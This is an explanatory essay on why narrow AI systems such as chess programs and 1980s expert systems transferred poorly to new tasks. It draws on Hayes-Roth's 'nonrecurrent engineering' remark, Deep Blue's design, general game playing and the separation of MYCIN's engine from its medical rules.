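# Narrow and general intelligence: why a system built for chess cannot do other tasks, and whether modern AI has changed this

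## What did Hayes-Roth mean by "nonrecurrent engineering"?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems differ in how many kinds of task they can do. A narrow system performs one task, or a small family of tasks, and people must rebuild or retrain it before it can do others. The standard example is a chess program, which may beat every human player and still be unable to read a letter or play checkers. A general system performs many different tasks, or quickly learns them, without anyone rebuilding it. Generality is a matter of degree. A program that plays both chess and checkers is slightly more general than one that plays only chess. Human beings, who can cook, drive and do their accounts, are the usual benchmark for a high degree of generality.

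For most of AI's history, nearly every successful program was narrow, and success at one task helped its builders surprisingly little with the next. In 1998 the American computer scientist Frederick Hayes-Roth described this with a term from industrial cost accounting, calling a chess program a case of "nonrecurrent engineering".

### The forecast of 1984 and the answer of 1998

The journalist John Horgan told the story in *Will Artificial Intelligence Ever Live Up to Its Hype?*, published in Scientific American in December 2020. In 1984, while working for the technology magazine IEEE Spectrum, Horgan edited an article by Hayes-Roth forecasting that AI systems would soon take over the work of doctors, lawyers, financiers and other professionals. The article was very probably part of *The machine as partner of the new professional* (1984), a collection of eleven short pieces by Hayes-Roth,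 Wallich and colleagues in the magazine's June issue. The collection's subtitle describes expert systems as "coming to the rescue" of people whose instruments give them more data than a mind can process, and adds that these systems "may soon usurp human roles". That October, Harper's published Hayes-Roth's *The computer and the professional* (1984).

An expert system is a program that holds a specialist's knowledge as explicit rules, typically of the form "if these conditions hold, conclude this", and has a separate part that reasons from them. Hayes-Roth's *Knowledge-Based Expert Systems*, a survey of the American state of the art, gives his address as Teknowledge, a Palo Alto company that built such systems for clients.

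The forecast seemed plausible in 1984. The computer maker DEC used an expert system called XCON to turn customers' orders into working hardware configurations, and it estimated that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year, according to the historian Thomas Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM, 2024). Estimates of commercial investment reach about $1 billion for 1985 alone, according to *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026), which compares the 1980s AI boom with the present one.

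The money then went away, and Haigh describes a two-decade slump called the "AI winter", a name researchers were already using as a warning in 1984. Companies that had bought expert systems to save on experts had to hire new experts to maintain them. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its rules and the underlying software, and few other firms could afford that. Senator gives a longer list of reasons for the slump. Expert systems were brittle, giving unreliable answers at the edge of what their rules covered. They also could not learn, cost a great deal to build and maintain, and were "not easily adaptable". Only the last reason is Hayes-Roth's complaint about nonrecurrent engineering, so his remark explains at most part of the slump.

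Horgan tracked Hayes-Roth down while researching a book and asked how the predictions had held up. Hayes-Roth laughed and said, "You've got a mean streak." He conceded that AI had fallen short of expectations, and his explanation, as Horgan reports it, contains two separate claims.

Hayes-Roth said that an algorithm for a specialized task such as chess cannot easily be adapted to other purposes. This is Horgan's paraphrase, but he quotes the phrase "nonrecurrent engineering" directly. Hayes-Roth also said that minds are hard to replicate because they are very complicated systems, "both evolved and adapted through learning", which can "deal well and differentially with dozens of variables at one time".

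That programs are hard to adapt to new tasks does not imply that minds are hard to copy, or the reverse. A chess position consists of 64 squares, each empty or holding one of twelve kinds of piece, so a chess program already handles dozens of variables at once, yet it remains narrow. The number of variables therefore cannot be the whole difficulty, and the claim about minds must depend on its other words. "Differentially" presumably means giving each variable the weight that the situation calls for, and "adapted through learning" means that nobody has to tell a person in advance which variables those are.

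Two dozen yes-or-no variables can combine in 2^24 ways, or about 16.8 million, too many for anyone to write a rule for each by hand. But if most of the variables act independently, a rule that tests two or three of them covers millions of combinations, and a modest set of rules is enough. The first release of XCON had 480 rules. Haigh notes that Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford professor often called the father of expert systems, has always held that a few hundred well-chosen rules can match a high-functioning professional. Feigenbaum's position therefore differs from Hayes-Roth's 1998 view on how much the variables in expert work depend on one another, and on how much of that dependence an expert can put into words.

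This claim is in some tension with the 1984 article, whose subtitle (which may well be an editor's) recommends expert systems because instruments produce more data than the mind can process. Fourteen years later, the reason given for the systems' failure to replace the mind was the mind's skill with many variables. Both can be true, since a person may be poor at taking in long streams of readings but good at judging a complicated case. The figure of "dozens" was a remark in conversation, and it would take experimental psychology to establish how many variables people can weigh at once.

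### Why chess was the example

According to a 1983 account by Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck, the first generation of AI researchers believed that certain principles underlay all intelligent behavior. They thought they could isolate these principles in chess as well as anywhere, and then apply them to other work that needs intelligence. Muehlhauser (2016) quotes this account in a review of the history of AI forecasts for the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years.

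It took forty years, until IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, the year before Hayes-Roth spoke to Horgan. Building it had not produced the general principles. Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field who had been among its greatest optimists in the 1960s, made a similar complaint in *Chapter 8 "Smart Machines"* (1996): each expert system served a single specialized application, and chess programs could not recognize text.

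The 1984 forecast, however, did not depend on the old hope about chess. Muehlhauser concludes that the enthusiasm of the early 1980s was mainly about commercially useful systems with narrow purposes, and only rarely about machines with the general abilities of a human adult. On that view, AI could replace lawyers, doctors and financiers with many narrow systems, provided that each was cheap enough to build. But a profession consists of many tasks. Senator points out that programs for medical diagnosis brought doctors little benefit, because diagnosis is a small part of a doctor's job. A company would have needed many systems to replace one doctor and far more to replace several professions, so the cost of building each additional system was decisive.

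### The cost of starting again

Engineers usually say "nonrecurring" where Hayes-Roth said "nonrecurrent". Nonrecurring engineering is the work of designing, developing and testing a product before the first unit leaves the factory, and its cost includes special tools and test equipment. The maker pays this cost once, but pays recurring costs, such as materials and labor, for every unit. A high nonrecurring cost is acceptable if it is spread over enough units. If a device costs $1 million to design and $5 per unit to make, each unit costs $1,005 in a run of a thousand and $6 in a run of a million.

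A one-time engineering cost can be spread over copies or over tasks, and Hayes-Roth's complaint concerns tasks. Another copy of a program costs almost nothing to make, so a company that sells a million copies of a chess program spreads its engineering cost very thinly. But every copy only plays chess, and if the company wants a program that reads X-rays, it must pay for the engineering again. This makes "nonrecurring" a slightly odd term, since the trouble in AI was that the cost kept recurring. Hayes-Roth may have meant only that the work was good for one occasion. Horgan gives the term one sentence, and the reading here is the one that best fits how engineers use it.

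A little algebra shows what is at stake. Let F be the cost of building a system for one task from nothing, and let K be the number of tasks. Building them all separately costs K×F. Now suppose that someone first builds a shared base, at a cost of B, and then adapts it to each task at a cost of a. The total is B + K×a. The shared base is cheaper when

B + K×a < K×F, which is to say when K > B/(F − a),

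as long as a is smaller than F. Take F = 10, B = 100 and a = 1, figures chosen only for illustration. Then B/(F − a) is 100/9, or about 11.1, and the base wins from the twelfth task.

| Number of tasks (K) | Built separately (K×F) | Shared base (B + K×a) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 101 |
| 5 | 50 | 105 |
| 11 | 110 | 111 |
| 12 | 120 | 112 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 200 |

For a single task, the base costs ten times as much as a narrow system. This partly explains why sensible companies kept building narrow systems, since each customer had one problem. For a hundred tasks, the base costs a fifth as much as building each system separately, and as the number of tasks K grows, its average cost per task, B/K + a, falls toward a.

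The result is very sensitive to the cost of adaptation. If a rises from 1 to 5, the two routes cost the same at twenty tasks, and the base is cheaper only beyond that. At a = 9, it is cheaper only beyond a hundred tasks. If a is equal to F or higher, the base is never cheaper, however many tasks there are. A finished chess program is a base that somebody has already paid for, so B no longer matters and only a and F need to be compared. Hayes-Roth's claim that such a program "cannot be easily adapted" means that a is close to F or even above it, and if it is above F, a builder does better to start afresh.

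The formula assumes that every task costs the same and that both routes give equally good results, and it ignores upkeep, which defeated many owners of expert systems. It also assumes that B is known in advance and that spending it is sure to make a small. The most ambitious attempt of the period to build a shared base was Cyc, which Doug Lenat led from the 1980s. He wanted to write down enough everyday knowledge for a machine to pick up the rest by reading, and he estimated the work at about 2,000 person-years. This was, in effect, an estimate of B, with the promise that a would then fall close to zero. Haigh reports that an industrial consortium gave the project 400 researchers and more than $500 million, but that the grand vision did not materialize, in part because a single consistent body of knowledge proved impossible to build.

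### What might carry over

Psychologists and AI researchers use the word "transfer" for the effect that something built or learned for one task has on performance at another. Transfer is near if the two tasks are alike, as when someone who can drive a car drives a van. It is far if they are not, as it would be if chess lessons improved a child's arithmetic. As with generality, there is no sharp line, and people may disagree about whether two tasks are alike. Transfer can also be negative, as when a pedestrian from Paris looks the wrong way on a London street out of a habit that worked at home.

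Three different things may transfer from one programming project to another. The first is the finished system, meaning the working program or trained network as it stands. The second is the method that produced the system, which somebody can run again on new material. The third is the know-how that the builders take with them.

The formula describes reusing a finished system, where a is the cost of the changes. Someone who reuses only a method saves the labor of inventing it but still has to supply new knowledge or training for each task, which may be most of F. Know-how lowers F itself, because builders who have already made their mistakes on one program can build the next for less, even if the two share no code.

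People who built expert systems in one field could evidently use their skills in very different ones. Feigenbaum's group at Stanford built Dendral, which worked out the structure of chemical compounds, and then Mycin, which diagnosed blood infections. Peter Hart, who co-invented a well-known search algorithm, went on to work on a system for geologists, then ran an AI laboratory for an oil-services company, and in 1983 helped found an expert-systems firm.

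In Horgan's paraphrase, Hayes-Roth speaks of "algorithms", which could mean either finished systems or methods. The claim is hard to dispute for the finished systems of 1998, since Deep Blue could not have analysed a legal brief. It is bolder as a claim about methods, and much more open to counterexample, because a procedure for looking ahead through possible moves might well help someone plan deliveries. The claim can hardly have covered know-how, because Teknowledge and its competitors, according to Senator, sold consulting services as well as software tools, and a consultant's skill is worth paying for only if it carries over from one client's problem to the next.

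## What is inside a chess program, and which parts could do anything else?

A chess program of the 1990s consisted of several parts, some of which had very little to do with chess, although Hayes-Roth spoke of a chess algorithm as a single thing. Whether such a program could do other work depends on which part is meant.

Almost all chess programs follow a design that the mathematician Claude Shannon outlined in 1949. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (1999), by Feng-hsiung Hsu, the engineer who designed Deep Blue's processors, divides this design into three components. A move generator lists the legal moves in a position. An evaluation function scores a position. Search looks ahead through possible moves and replies, and uses the scores to choose the best move. Strong programs also have an opening book, a stored collection of good moves for the start of the game, and endgame tables,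 which hold the correct result of every position with only a few pieces left.

### How the program chooses a move

Programmers call the basic search rule minimax. Suppose a computer could follow every line of play to the end of the game. The evaluation function would then need only three values: +1 if the program wins, 0 for a draw and −1 if it loses. When the program is to move, a position is worth the highest value among the positions one move away. When the opponent is to move, the position is worth the lowest, because a sensible opponent will pick whatever is worst for the program. The program can work backward from the finished games to give every position a value, then play the move that leads to the highest.

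Chess has far too many lines of play to follow each one to the end of the game. Shannon therefore proposed stopping after a limited number of moves and giving the positions reached an estimated score, which most programs express in pawns or hundredths of a pawn. The minimax rule then works on the estimates just as it would on real results.

In a small example, the program can play move A or move B, and it looks only as far as the opponent's reply. After A the opponent has two replies, which lead to positions scored 3 and 5. The opponent will choose the reply that leads to 3, so A is worth 3. The first reply to B that the program checks leads to a position scored 2. B is therefore worth at most 2, whatever the other replies lead to, and because A already guarantees 3, the program can reject B without checking them.

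This shortcut is called alpha-beta pruning, after two numbers the program keeps as it searches. Alpha is the best score the program has secured so far, and beta is the best the opponent has secured. Pruning never lowers the value of the chosen move, because it skips only work that could not have affected the choice.

The saving depends on the order in which the program examines moves. Suppose that B has two replies, scored 2 and 9, and that the program starts with B. It must examine both replies to find that B is worth 2, and then both replies to A, which makes four positions where the other order needed three. The difference grows quickly with depth. If every position offers b moves and the program looks d plies ahead (a ply is one move by one player), plain minimax examines b^d final positions. If d is even and the best moves come first, alpha-beta examines only 2b^(d/2) − 1. With 40 moves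 in each position and four plies, that is 3,199 positions instead of 2,560,000. Hsu writes that good ordering lets a program search about twice as deep in practice, and that the worst possible ordering saves nothing.

Stopping the search at a fixed point also causes errors. If the search stops just after a queen has captured a pawn, the program counts the extra pawn but misses that the opponent can take the queen on the next move. Chess programs therefore use quiescence search, which continues through captures until the position is quiet. According to Hsu, an early measurement found this as valuable as four more plies of ordinary search. It multiplies the number of positions searched by two to four, while four more plies can multiply it by a thousand.

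Nothing in minimax or alpha-beta refers to a king, a pawn or a board. The scores 3, 5 and 2 could come from any two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

### Deep Blue

Deep Blue had 30 general-purpose IBM processors and 480 special chess chips. Each chip could examine 2 to 2.5 million positions per second, and the whole machine sustained about 200 million. In a 12-ply search, one processor worked through the first four plies, all 30 shared the next four, and the chips did the last four along with the quiescence search. Along forcing lines, where one side has few sensible replies, the search went as deep as 40 plies.

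Each chip was a complete chess machine, with the legal moves and the evaluation function built into its circuits. Hsu estimates that a general-purpose computer needs up to 40,000 instructions to process one chess position, while the chip took about ten clock cycles. Building chess into the circuits made the chip this fast, but also made it unusable for any other task.

Deep Blue's evaluation function added up the weights of the features its chip detected in a position, such as an isolated pawn (one with no friendly pawn on either neighboring file). In the team's main technical paper of 2002, Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Hsu count about 8,000 features and report that people set most of the weights by hand. According to slides from the Hot Chips conference, the designers aimed first to include every evaluation term from chess books and then to invent terms for every known weakness of computers,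 with speed a secondary goal.

The team had learned this by losing the first match, in 1996. Deep Blue was level with Kasparov after four games, but Kasparov then found the gaps in its chess knowledge and easily won the last two. For the rematch, Hsu made each weight adjustable from software, and the team changed weights between games. Hsu remarks that this meant he didn't have to play chess well himself, since he needed to know only whether a feature was important. Grandmasters knew the rest, and they also wrote most of the opening book, which held about 4,000 positions. The team supplemented the book with statistics from some 700,000 master games. The endgame tables covered every position with five or fewer pieces.

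### What each part would be worth elsewhere

The table gives a rough estimate of how useful each part would be for checkers, Go and medical diagnosis, given what programmers knew in the 1990s.

| Part | Checkers | Go | Medical diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move generator | Small rewrite | Small rewrite | No rulebook to write it from |
| Minimax and alpha-beta | Work unchanged | Run, but cannot look far enough ahead | Wrong kind of problem |
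| Evaluation function | New features and weights | New, and nobody knew how to write a good one | No use |
| Opening book | New contents | New contents | No use |
| Endgame tables | Same method, new tables | Hardly any use | No use |
| Chess chips | No use | No use | No use |

Search is the part of a chess program that carries over best to other games. It needs known rules, so that the program can work out exactly what each move leads to, discrete moves that it can list, and a definition of winning. Checkers meets all these conditions, and *Does Deep-Blue use AI?* (Korf, 1997) recalls that Arthur Samuel's checkers program, from the late 1950s, appeared alongside chess in the earliest AI textbooks. Related methods have also been used in games that look quite different. *The Future of Chess-Playing Technologies* (DeCoste), written shortly before the 1997 rematch, describes a world-class bridge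 program by Matthew Ginsberg that relies on a generalized transposition table, the memory in which a chess program stores positions it has already searched. Ginsberg's program stores whole classes of equivalent positions instead of single ones.

Go also meets the conditions, so the method is valid for it, but the method failed there because Go has too many possible moves. A chess position offers about 40 moves and a Go position up to 361. With perfect move ordering, a 12-ply search of chess examines about 8 billion final positions, which would take Deep Blue about 41 seconds at 200 million positions per second. A 12-ply search at 361 moves per position examines about 4.4 × 10^15 final positions, which would take more than eight months at the same speed.

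Diagnosis does not meet the conditions. A programmer could list a doctor's "moves" (questions, tests and treatments), but nobody can calculate exactly what state each will leave the patient in. Minimax also assumes an opponent who picks the worst reply, so a doctor who reasoned that way would treat every headache as a brain tumor. The programmer could replace the lowest value with an average weighted by probability, but collecting the probabilities is much of the work of building a diagnostic program. There is also no agreed score for outcomes, since patients may differ on how much pain they would accept for a lower risk of stroke.

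Only the form of a chess program's evaluation function carries over to other games. A checkers program can also add up weighted features, but the features have to be about checkers. A method for setting the weights might transfer too. *The Current and Future Role of Chess in Artificial Intelligence* (Levinson, Hsu and colleagues, 1991) presents the views of five researchers on a conference panel. Hsu reported that strong players had revised the evaluation function of Deep Thought, Deep Blue's predecessor, several times without significant improvement, and had sometimes made it worse. He proposed that people should only name the important features, and that the weights should be set mostly by statistics from recorded games. That procedure would suit any game with enough good records.

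Endgame tables divide in a similar way. A programmer builds them backward, starting from positions in which the game is over and marking the positions that lead to them. The same procedure works for checkers, because captures leave fewer pieces on the board. In Go, players keep adding stones, so a game ends with a crowded board, and a table of positions with five stones would describe the opening rather than the endgame.

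IBM's *Deep Blue*, a page on the company's history, claims that the machine's architecture found wide use in financial modeling and inspired advances in data mining and drug development. IBM is describing its own product, but the claim is plausible for the general-purpose part of the machine. IndustryWeek noted at the time that the underlying computer, the RS/6000 SP, was not developed to play chess and that similar systems were in use at more than 2,800 sites. Because the computer was general-purpose before anyone attached a chess chip to it, IBM's examples show that parallel computing has many uses but provide very little evidence about chess programs.

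A better example of far transfer comes from DeCoste, who worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. A search method called B* gives each chess position an optimistic and a pessimistic score instead of a single number. This gave DeCoste the idea for a program that learns upper and lower limits for spacecraft sensor readings, so that an alarm can sound when a reading falls outside them. DeCoste knew both fields and applied the idea from chess to monitoring the Space Shuttle himself, without reusing any of the parts in the table. He had not yet shown that the learning method improved chess.

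### The fruit fly of AI

In the 1990s, people disagreed about whether this was a good return on decades of work. A slogan in that dispute was that chess is the *Drosophila*, or fruit fly, of AI. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", often repeated it. In *The Fruitfly on the Fly*, McCarthy (1989) credits the remark to the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod, who may have needed to justify using physicists' computer time on a chess match. Geneticists study fruit flies because they breed in two weeks and thousands of them fit in a bottle. The historian Ensmenger, in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, similarly explains that chess is familiar and relatively simple but can still yield knowledge about more complex systems.

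McCarthy (1997) thought that the field had wasted chess as a research subject. In *AI as Sport*, a review published a month after Kasparov's defeat, he wrote that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding fruit flies to race. There would have been some science, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies."

McCarthy complained that chess programs made little use of the methods people use. People ignore most legal moves and think about a few. They reject a move because a similar one failed in a similar position. They also split the board into regions, study each separately and then consider how the regions affect one another. Early programs had tried ignoring moves and reasoning by analogy, but tournament programmers dropped both because examining every move won more games. McCarthy acknowledged in a footnote that Deep Blue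 skipped some moves deep in its search. Nobody knew how to program the splitting of the board well, and he considered it indispensable for Go. He asked readers to imagine chess on a board of 8 by 32 squares, where people would play almost as well as before but programs of the existing kind could not search deeply.

The 1991 panel had already heard a similar criticism from Jonathan Schaeffer, who worked on chess programs himself. He granted that the field had shown how far brute-force search can go, and that iterative deepening (searching one ply deep, then two, then three, and using each result to guide the next) was useful in other kinds of search. But he judged that most current work was "engineering, not science". Making a move generator 10% faster was considered worthwhile, but nobody was building tools that let others define chess knowledge. Such tools might have made the next program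 easier to build, so Schaeffer's complaint is close to Hayes-Roth's.

David Wilkins, on the same panel, rated chess's past contributions to AI more highly. He listed ideas that had spread from chess to other areas of AI, including alpha-beta, iterative deepening and the enumeration of endgame positions, and thought this a remarkable result for a poorly funded subject. He expected chess to contribute less from then on, because brute force now worked well on faster hardware, and he recommended Go instead.

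The matches against Kasparov also started a dispute over whether Deep Blue used artificial intelligence. IBM said on its web pages that it did not. Korf, writing before the rematch was decided, objected that alpha-beta search with an estimated score is among the oldest techniques in AI, and suspected that the company simply wanted to avoid a tainted label. After the rematch, Herbert Simon, whose 1957 forecast had finally come true, raised a different objection with the computer scientist Toshinori Munakata. In the second half of *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997), they argued that IBM, by emphasizing computing power, had missed the reason for the victory.

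Simon and Munakata concluded that most of Deep Blue's improvement after 1996 came from chess knowledge. The machine had become about twice as fast, but that added only about half a ply to its search. After pruning, the search had perhaps four or five branches at each ply, so one more ply took at least four times as long. Yet grandmasters who watched the match saw a marked change in the quality of its play, especially in how differently it handled different kinds of position. The added knowledge included a larger opening book, better position scores, and weights that changed with the pattern of pieces, so that a bishop might be worth more with one arrangement of pawns than with another. Hsu later confirmed part of this. More programming could have made the machine two to four times faster, but the team chose to spend the effort on chess knowledge.

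Simon and Munakata concluded optimistically that knowledge can take the place of speed in other complex tasks, and listed possible applications from scheduling to weather forecasting. But their analysis suggests a less optimistic answer to Hayes-Roth's question. They noted that Deep Blue held far more knowledge, relative to the size of its subject, than a typical expert system. If that knowledge won the match, the victory depended most on the parts of the program that are least useful for other tasks.

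### Why skill at chess means less in a program

A program can play chess at a high level without the general abilities that people use to learn the game, if its builders supply enough knowledge of chess or enough computation. Chollet (2019) uses this point in *On the Measure of Intelligence* to explain why skill at chess did not give machines wider abilities, and writes that "there is no clear path from the specific to the general." People have to learn chess using general abilities such as planning, memory and learning from study, so playing well is good evidence that a person has them, and a strong player can usually learn many other things. The psychologist and computer scientist Allen Newell listed such abilities in 1973, and many researchers assumed that a machine would need them too.

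An endgame that McCarthy discussed in 1989 shows how differently a person and a program can solve the same problem. In the position, only the kings and one white pawn can move. A human player sees that White's king can walk around the blocked pawns and capture one on the far side. Black's king has to stay within a set of eight squares to stop the free pawn from becoming a queen. For most of the walk, it makes no difference which of those squares it stands on, so the player can ignore Black's individual moves. The plan takes at most ten moves. It would take fourteen if the white king started farther away, but the problem would be no harder for a person. When McCarthy gave the position to programs at that year's world computer championship, all those tested solved it in three to twenty seconds by brute force, with the help of transposition tables. They did not use the idea of treating the eight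 squares as one, which people could also apply to problems outside chess.

Chollet adds that onlookers tend to confuse the intelligence of the engineers with that of the program they write, though only the engineers could have gone on to solve a different problem. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) criticized Deep Blue as narrow because it could win a game but could neither recognize a chess piece nor talk about the game it had just won. McDermott did not fault the program for relying on blind computation, pointing out that any explanation of intelligence must break it down into steps that are not themselves intelligent.

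Chollet goes further and holds that even what the researchers learned from building a chess champion applied only to similar board games. That seems too strong, given DeCoste's sensor limits. The claim is much easier to defend if it is about the finished program, which could not play even a similar board game until somebody rewrote it.

### Programs that read the rules

One way to prevent people from tailoring a program to a single game such as chess is to keep the game secret until the match begins. Wilkins proposed this in 1991, crediting many of the ideas to Barney Pell. Each program would receive the rules for moving pieces and winning, and would have to play before anyone could tune an evaluation function.

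An annual contest in general game playing has worked this way since 2005. According to an IEEE Spectrum report from early 2015, a program has five or ten minutes to study an unfamiliar game and then one minute for each move. It receives the rules in Game Description Language, a formal notation that specifies the starting position, the legal moves, what each move changes, when the game ends and who has won. The rules of chess take about four pages in this notation. The program can derive its own move generator from the rules and then search as it would in any other game.

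The program still needs an evaluation function, but nobody has told it what a good position looks like. The first programs used a rule of thumb that applies to many games: prefer positions in which you have many moves and your opponent has few. This had limited success, and the programs still struggled to beat people in the first contest, in 2005. From 2007 a second generation used Monte Carlo search, which plays out a position many times with random moves and uses each side's share of wins as the score. This requires no knowledge of the game beyond its rules. A third generation made better use of the study period by analyzing the rules so that it could play more efficiently afterward. People have not beaten the programs since the 2005 contest.

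General game playing reduces the work of adapting a program to a new game (a in the cost formula) to writing a few pages of rules, but the programs play considerably worse than specialized ones. They have no opening book, endgame tables or features chosen by experts. Simon and Munakata attributed most of Deep Blue's improvement to its opening book and the way it scored positions. *IEEE Spectrum* did not expect general players to compete with specialized programs at Go or two-player poker.

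Such a program is more general than Deep Blue, but it can only handle tasks with exact rules. Michael Genesereth, a Stanford computer scientist who works on these programs, hoped to apply them to corporate and government regulations, which are at least written down. A hospital also has many written rules, but they don't specify how a drug will affect a particular patient.

### Positions that Stockfish misjudges

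Specialized programs meanwhile became much stronger. By late 2018 a chess app on a smartphone could beat Deep Blue's standard of play, as Kasparov himself wrote in the journal Science. Stockfish, a free program with thousands of contributors, has a rating of about 3,700, against a human record of 2,882. It still combines alpha-beta search with an evaluation function, although a small neural network now supplies the score. (Programs such as AlphaZero, which learn a game by playing against themselves, are a separate development.)

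Yet Stockfish misjudges some positions that a beginner can assess correctly. The forum post *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence* presents one in which White has extra pieces, including rooks, but no way through to the black king, a defense chess players call a fortress. Black does not have to capture anything and can move the king back and forth indefinitely, so the position is an obvious draw, but Stockfish scores it as winning for White. The score changes only when someone plays the moves out far enough for the search to reach the fifty-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. According to the post, Leela Chess Zero, which relies more heavily on a neural network, does no better.

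The evidence is a constructed position and one remembered case from a puzzle, so it does not establish how often this flaw worsens Stockfish's results in real games, though it probably doesn't do so often. A commenter on the post explains that fortresses are fairly rare and that every change to Stockfish has to pass a long series of games between versions of the program. Code that detects fortresses has seldom added enough strength to justify the extra complexity. The commenter thinks it would not be hard to make a slightly weaker version without the flaw.

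Schaeffer told the 1991 panel that it was still very easy to set up a position that a computer could not understand, even if the machine ran a thousand times faster. That remark has held up better than his prediction in the same talk that conventional methods would not defeat the world champion for a long time, which Deep Blue proved wrong within six years. A person recognizes the fortress by seeing that White cannot break through however long the game goes on. The reasoning is similar in McCarthy's endgame, where the player could disregard the black king's individual moves. In neither case does the person need to search deeper.

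## Why could knowledge written for one expert system not serve the next?

Hayes-Roth built expert systems, which search far less than the chess program Deep Blue did and rely mostly on a specialist's rules. Whether one expert system can help with the next therefore depends largely on whether its rules can be reused there.

A programmer known as a knowledge engineer interviews the specialist and writes the rules down, and the part that reasons from them, the inference engine, links them into chains. Two simplified rules for a car with a silent horn might read:

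- Rule 1: If the horn is silent, and the relay clicks when the driver presses the button, then the button circuit works.
- Rule 2: If the button circuit works, and no current leaves the relay while the driver presses the button, then replace the relay.

Many engines work backward from the goal. To find a repair, the engine picks Rule 2, because its conclusion is a repair. It cannot yet confirm the rule's first condition, that the button circuit works, so it looks for a rule with that conclusion and finds Rule 1. No other rule supplies Rule 1's conditions, so the engine asks the mechanic about the horn and the relay. If the answers confirm Rule 1, it returns to Rule 2 and asks about the current. The engine would follow the same procedure if its rules were about blood.

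Mycin, the Stanford program that diagnosed blood infections, worked in this way. It questioned a physician about symptoms and laboratory results, recommended antibiotics, attached a degree of certainty to its conclusions, and could explain its reasoning. *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984) reports that, in its intended use, Mycin scored better than practicing physicians and about as well as specialists in bacterial disease.

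### Hayes-Roth's account of 1997

Hayes-Roth stated his view most fully in a 1997 article for AI Magazine, a year before he spoke to Horgan. He was then chairman and chief executive of Teknowledge, but he spent most of his time as chief architect of a program for DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. He therefore knew the field both as a seller and from inside one of its main funders.

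He complained that each success in AI did little to help the next one, but he did not think that AI had failed. He counted thousands of expert systems in use for diagnosis and advice. He reported that a single program for targeting and scheduling flights in the Gulf War had, by the Defense Department's reckoning, more than repaid everything the department had ever spent on AI.

Hayes-Roth describes an application as having a problem solver at its core. The problem solver needs ways to represent facts, draw conclusions from them, and control which conclusions to pursue first. People then have to add knowledge: a model of the subject, the expertise of someone who has worked in it for years, and know-how about where to look for a solution. This step already made reuse difficult, because nobody could write the knowledge down independently of the program that would hold it. The engineer had to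 phrase each piece to work with the other pieces and with that particular kind of problem solver.

The problem solver must then fit into five environments, and Hayes-Roth wrote that this takes almost all the effort. He gave no measurements, but his examples make the claim believable.

- **The user interface.** Researchers often treated it as an afterthought, but for the user it *is* the application, and it accounted for a huge share of development cost.
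- **The operational environment**, meaning the way an organization uses the results. A schedule may be an agreed plan in one company, a contract in another and a means of controlling production in a third, so the same scheduling program has to be very different in each.
- **The task and information environment**, from which the program gets its data. Hayes-Roth thought the tools for this were poor.
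- **The systems and resources environment**, the other computers and networks that the program has to work with. He had seen this connection alone delay projects by years.
- **The development environment**, the languages and tools of the programmers. AI researchers had once had the best in the world, he thought, but most had given them up for inferior mainstream tools so that their work would fit in with everyone else's.

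Hayes-Roth also listed what successful projects had in common. They had a narrow scope, because getting knowledge out of people and recoding it was tedious. They had one objective, such as saving time, and stable surroundings, so that the builders could ignore special cases. The task came up dozens, hundreds or even thousands of times, which spread the one-time cost of development over many uses. The projects were small, by which he meant less than $50 million and usually much less. They also needed a lot of custom work by talented people, who took the best technique from each of several areas and adapted them to fit together.

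Hayes-Roth concluded that more useful systems were less general, because they had become useful by being adapted to one setting, and that there was "little productivity gain from one application to the next". Even two systems that contained some of the same knowledge might not work together, because each had combined it with different adaptations. For example, engineers could not easily connect a vision system from one application to a speech system from another to help the speech system identify what a speaker was referring to.

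The first conclusion has some independent support. *Practical Experiences in Trading Off Ontology Usability and Reusability* (1999) describes an attempt to share one ontology, an organized vocabulary of the things and relations in a subject, among several programs for planning air campaigns. The builders found it difficult to make the ontology suit one use well and still suit several. But this tradeoff usually holds rather than always, and Hayes-Roth limited his claim to the technology of the day. A spreadsheet, for example, is both extremely useful and very general because the user supplies all the knowledge, which an expert system was supposed to contain.

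The article also makes the 1998 remark about chess easier to interpret. Hayes-Roth filled a table with proven techniques and believed that knowledge engineering always works if somebody performs a reasoning task repeatedly and well, so he did not deny that methods carry over. But the finished system, and above all the knowledge in it, did not. The second conclusion is harder to reconcile with this, since a team with proven methods and past experience ought to build its next system for less. Perhaps the team did save money, but only a little compared with the cost of new knowledge and new surroundings.

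His remedy was to make knowledge reusable. He wanted what he called "multifaceted intelligence", a phrase he credited to his wife, the AI researcher Barbara Hayes-Roth. Such a system would move from one task to another as people do, without anyone spending a few years recoding its knowledge. Researchers would work on a few subjects for a long time and judge their work first by performance across several tasks. They would also keep knowledge about a subject separate from knowledge about a task, so that the same vision and planning skills could be used on a highway and inside a building.

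Hayes-Roth acknowledged that this was still far off. He knew of a few early systems that did more than one task, but none that people could apply to a new subject, and none that used the same knowledge for several functions. He was more optimistic about narrow systems, each built for one objective. In a note on Deep Blue's victory that May, he wrote that it was now reasonable to expect world-beating AI for any well-defined objective, given persistence and money.

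### Mycin without the medicine

In 1997, Hayes-Roth recognized only one technology for reuse, the tool kit, which people could use to build several systems. One such kit came out of Mycin, whose builders had wanted from the start to keep the medical knowledge separate from the engine. If the separation worked, someone should be able to replace the medical rules with others.

*Use of the MYCIN Inference Engine*, a chapter by the Mycin team, describes how Bill van Melle began to test this in the fall of 1974. He took a service manual for the 1975 Pontiac and chose the horn circuit for simplicity. Fifteen rules covered it (the pair at the start of this section simplifies one of them). The engine worked, although much of its machinery for weighing uncertain evidence went unused. Van Melle also found places where the programmers had built medical concepts into the engine. For example, the code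 sometimes used "organism" to mean "cause". With its medical knowledge removed, the program became EMYCIN, short for "Essential MYCIN".

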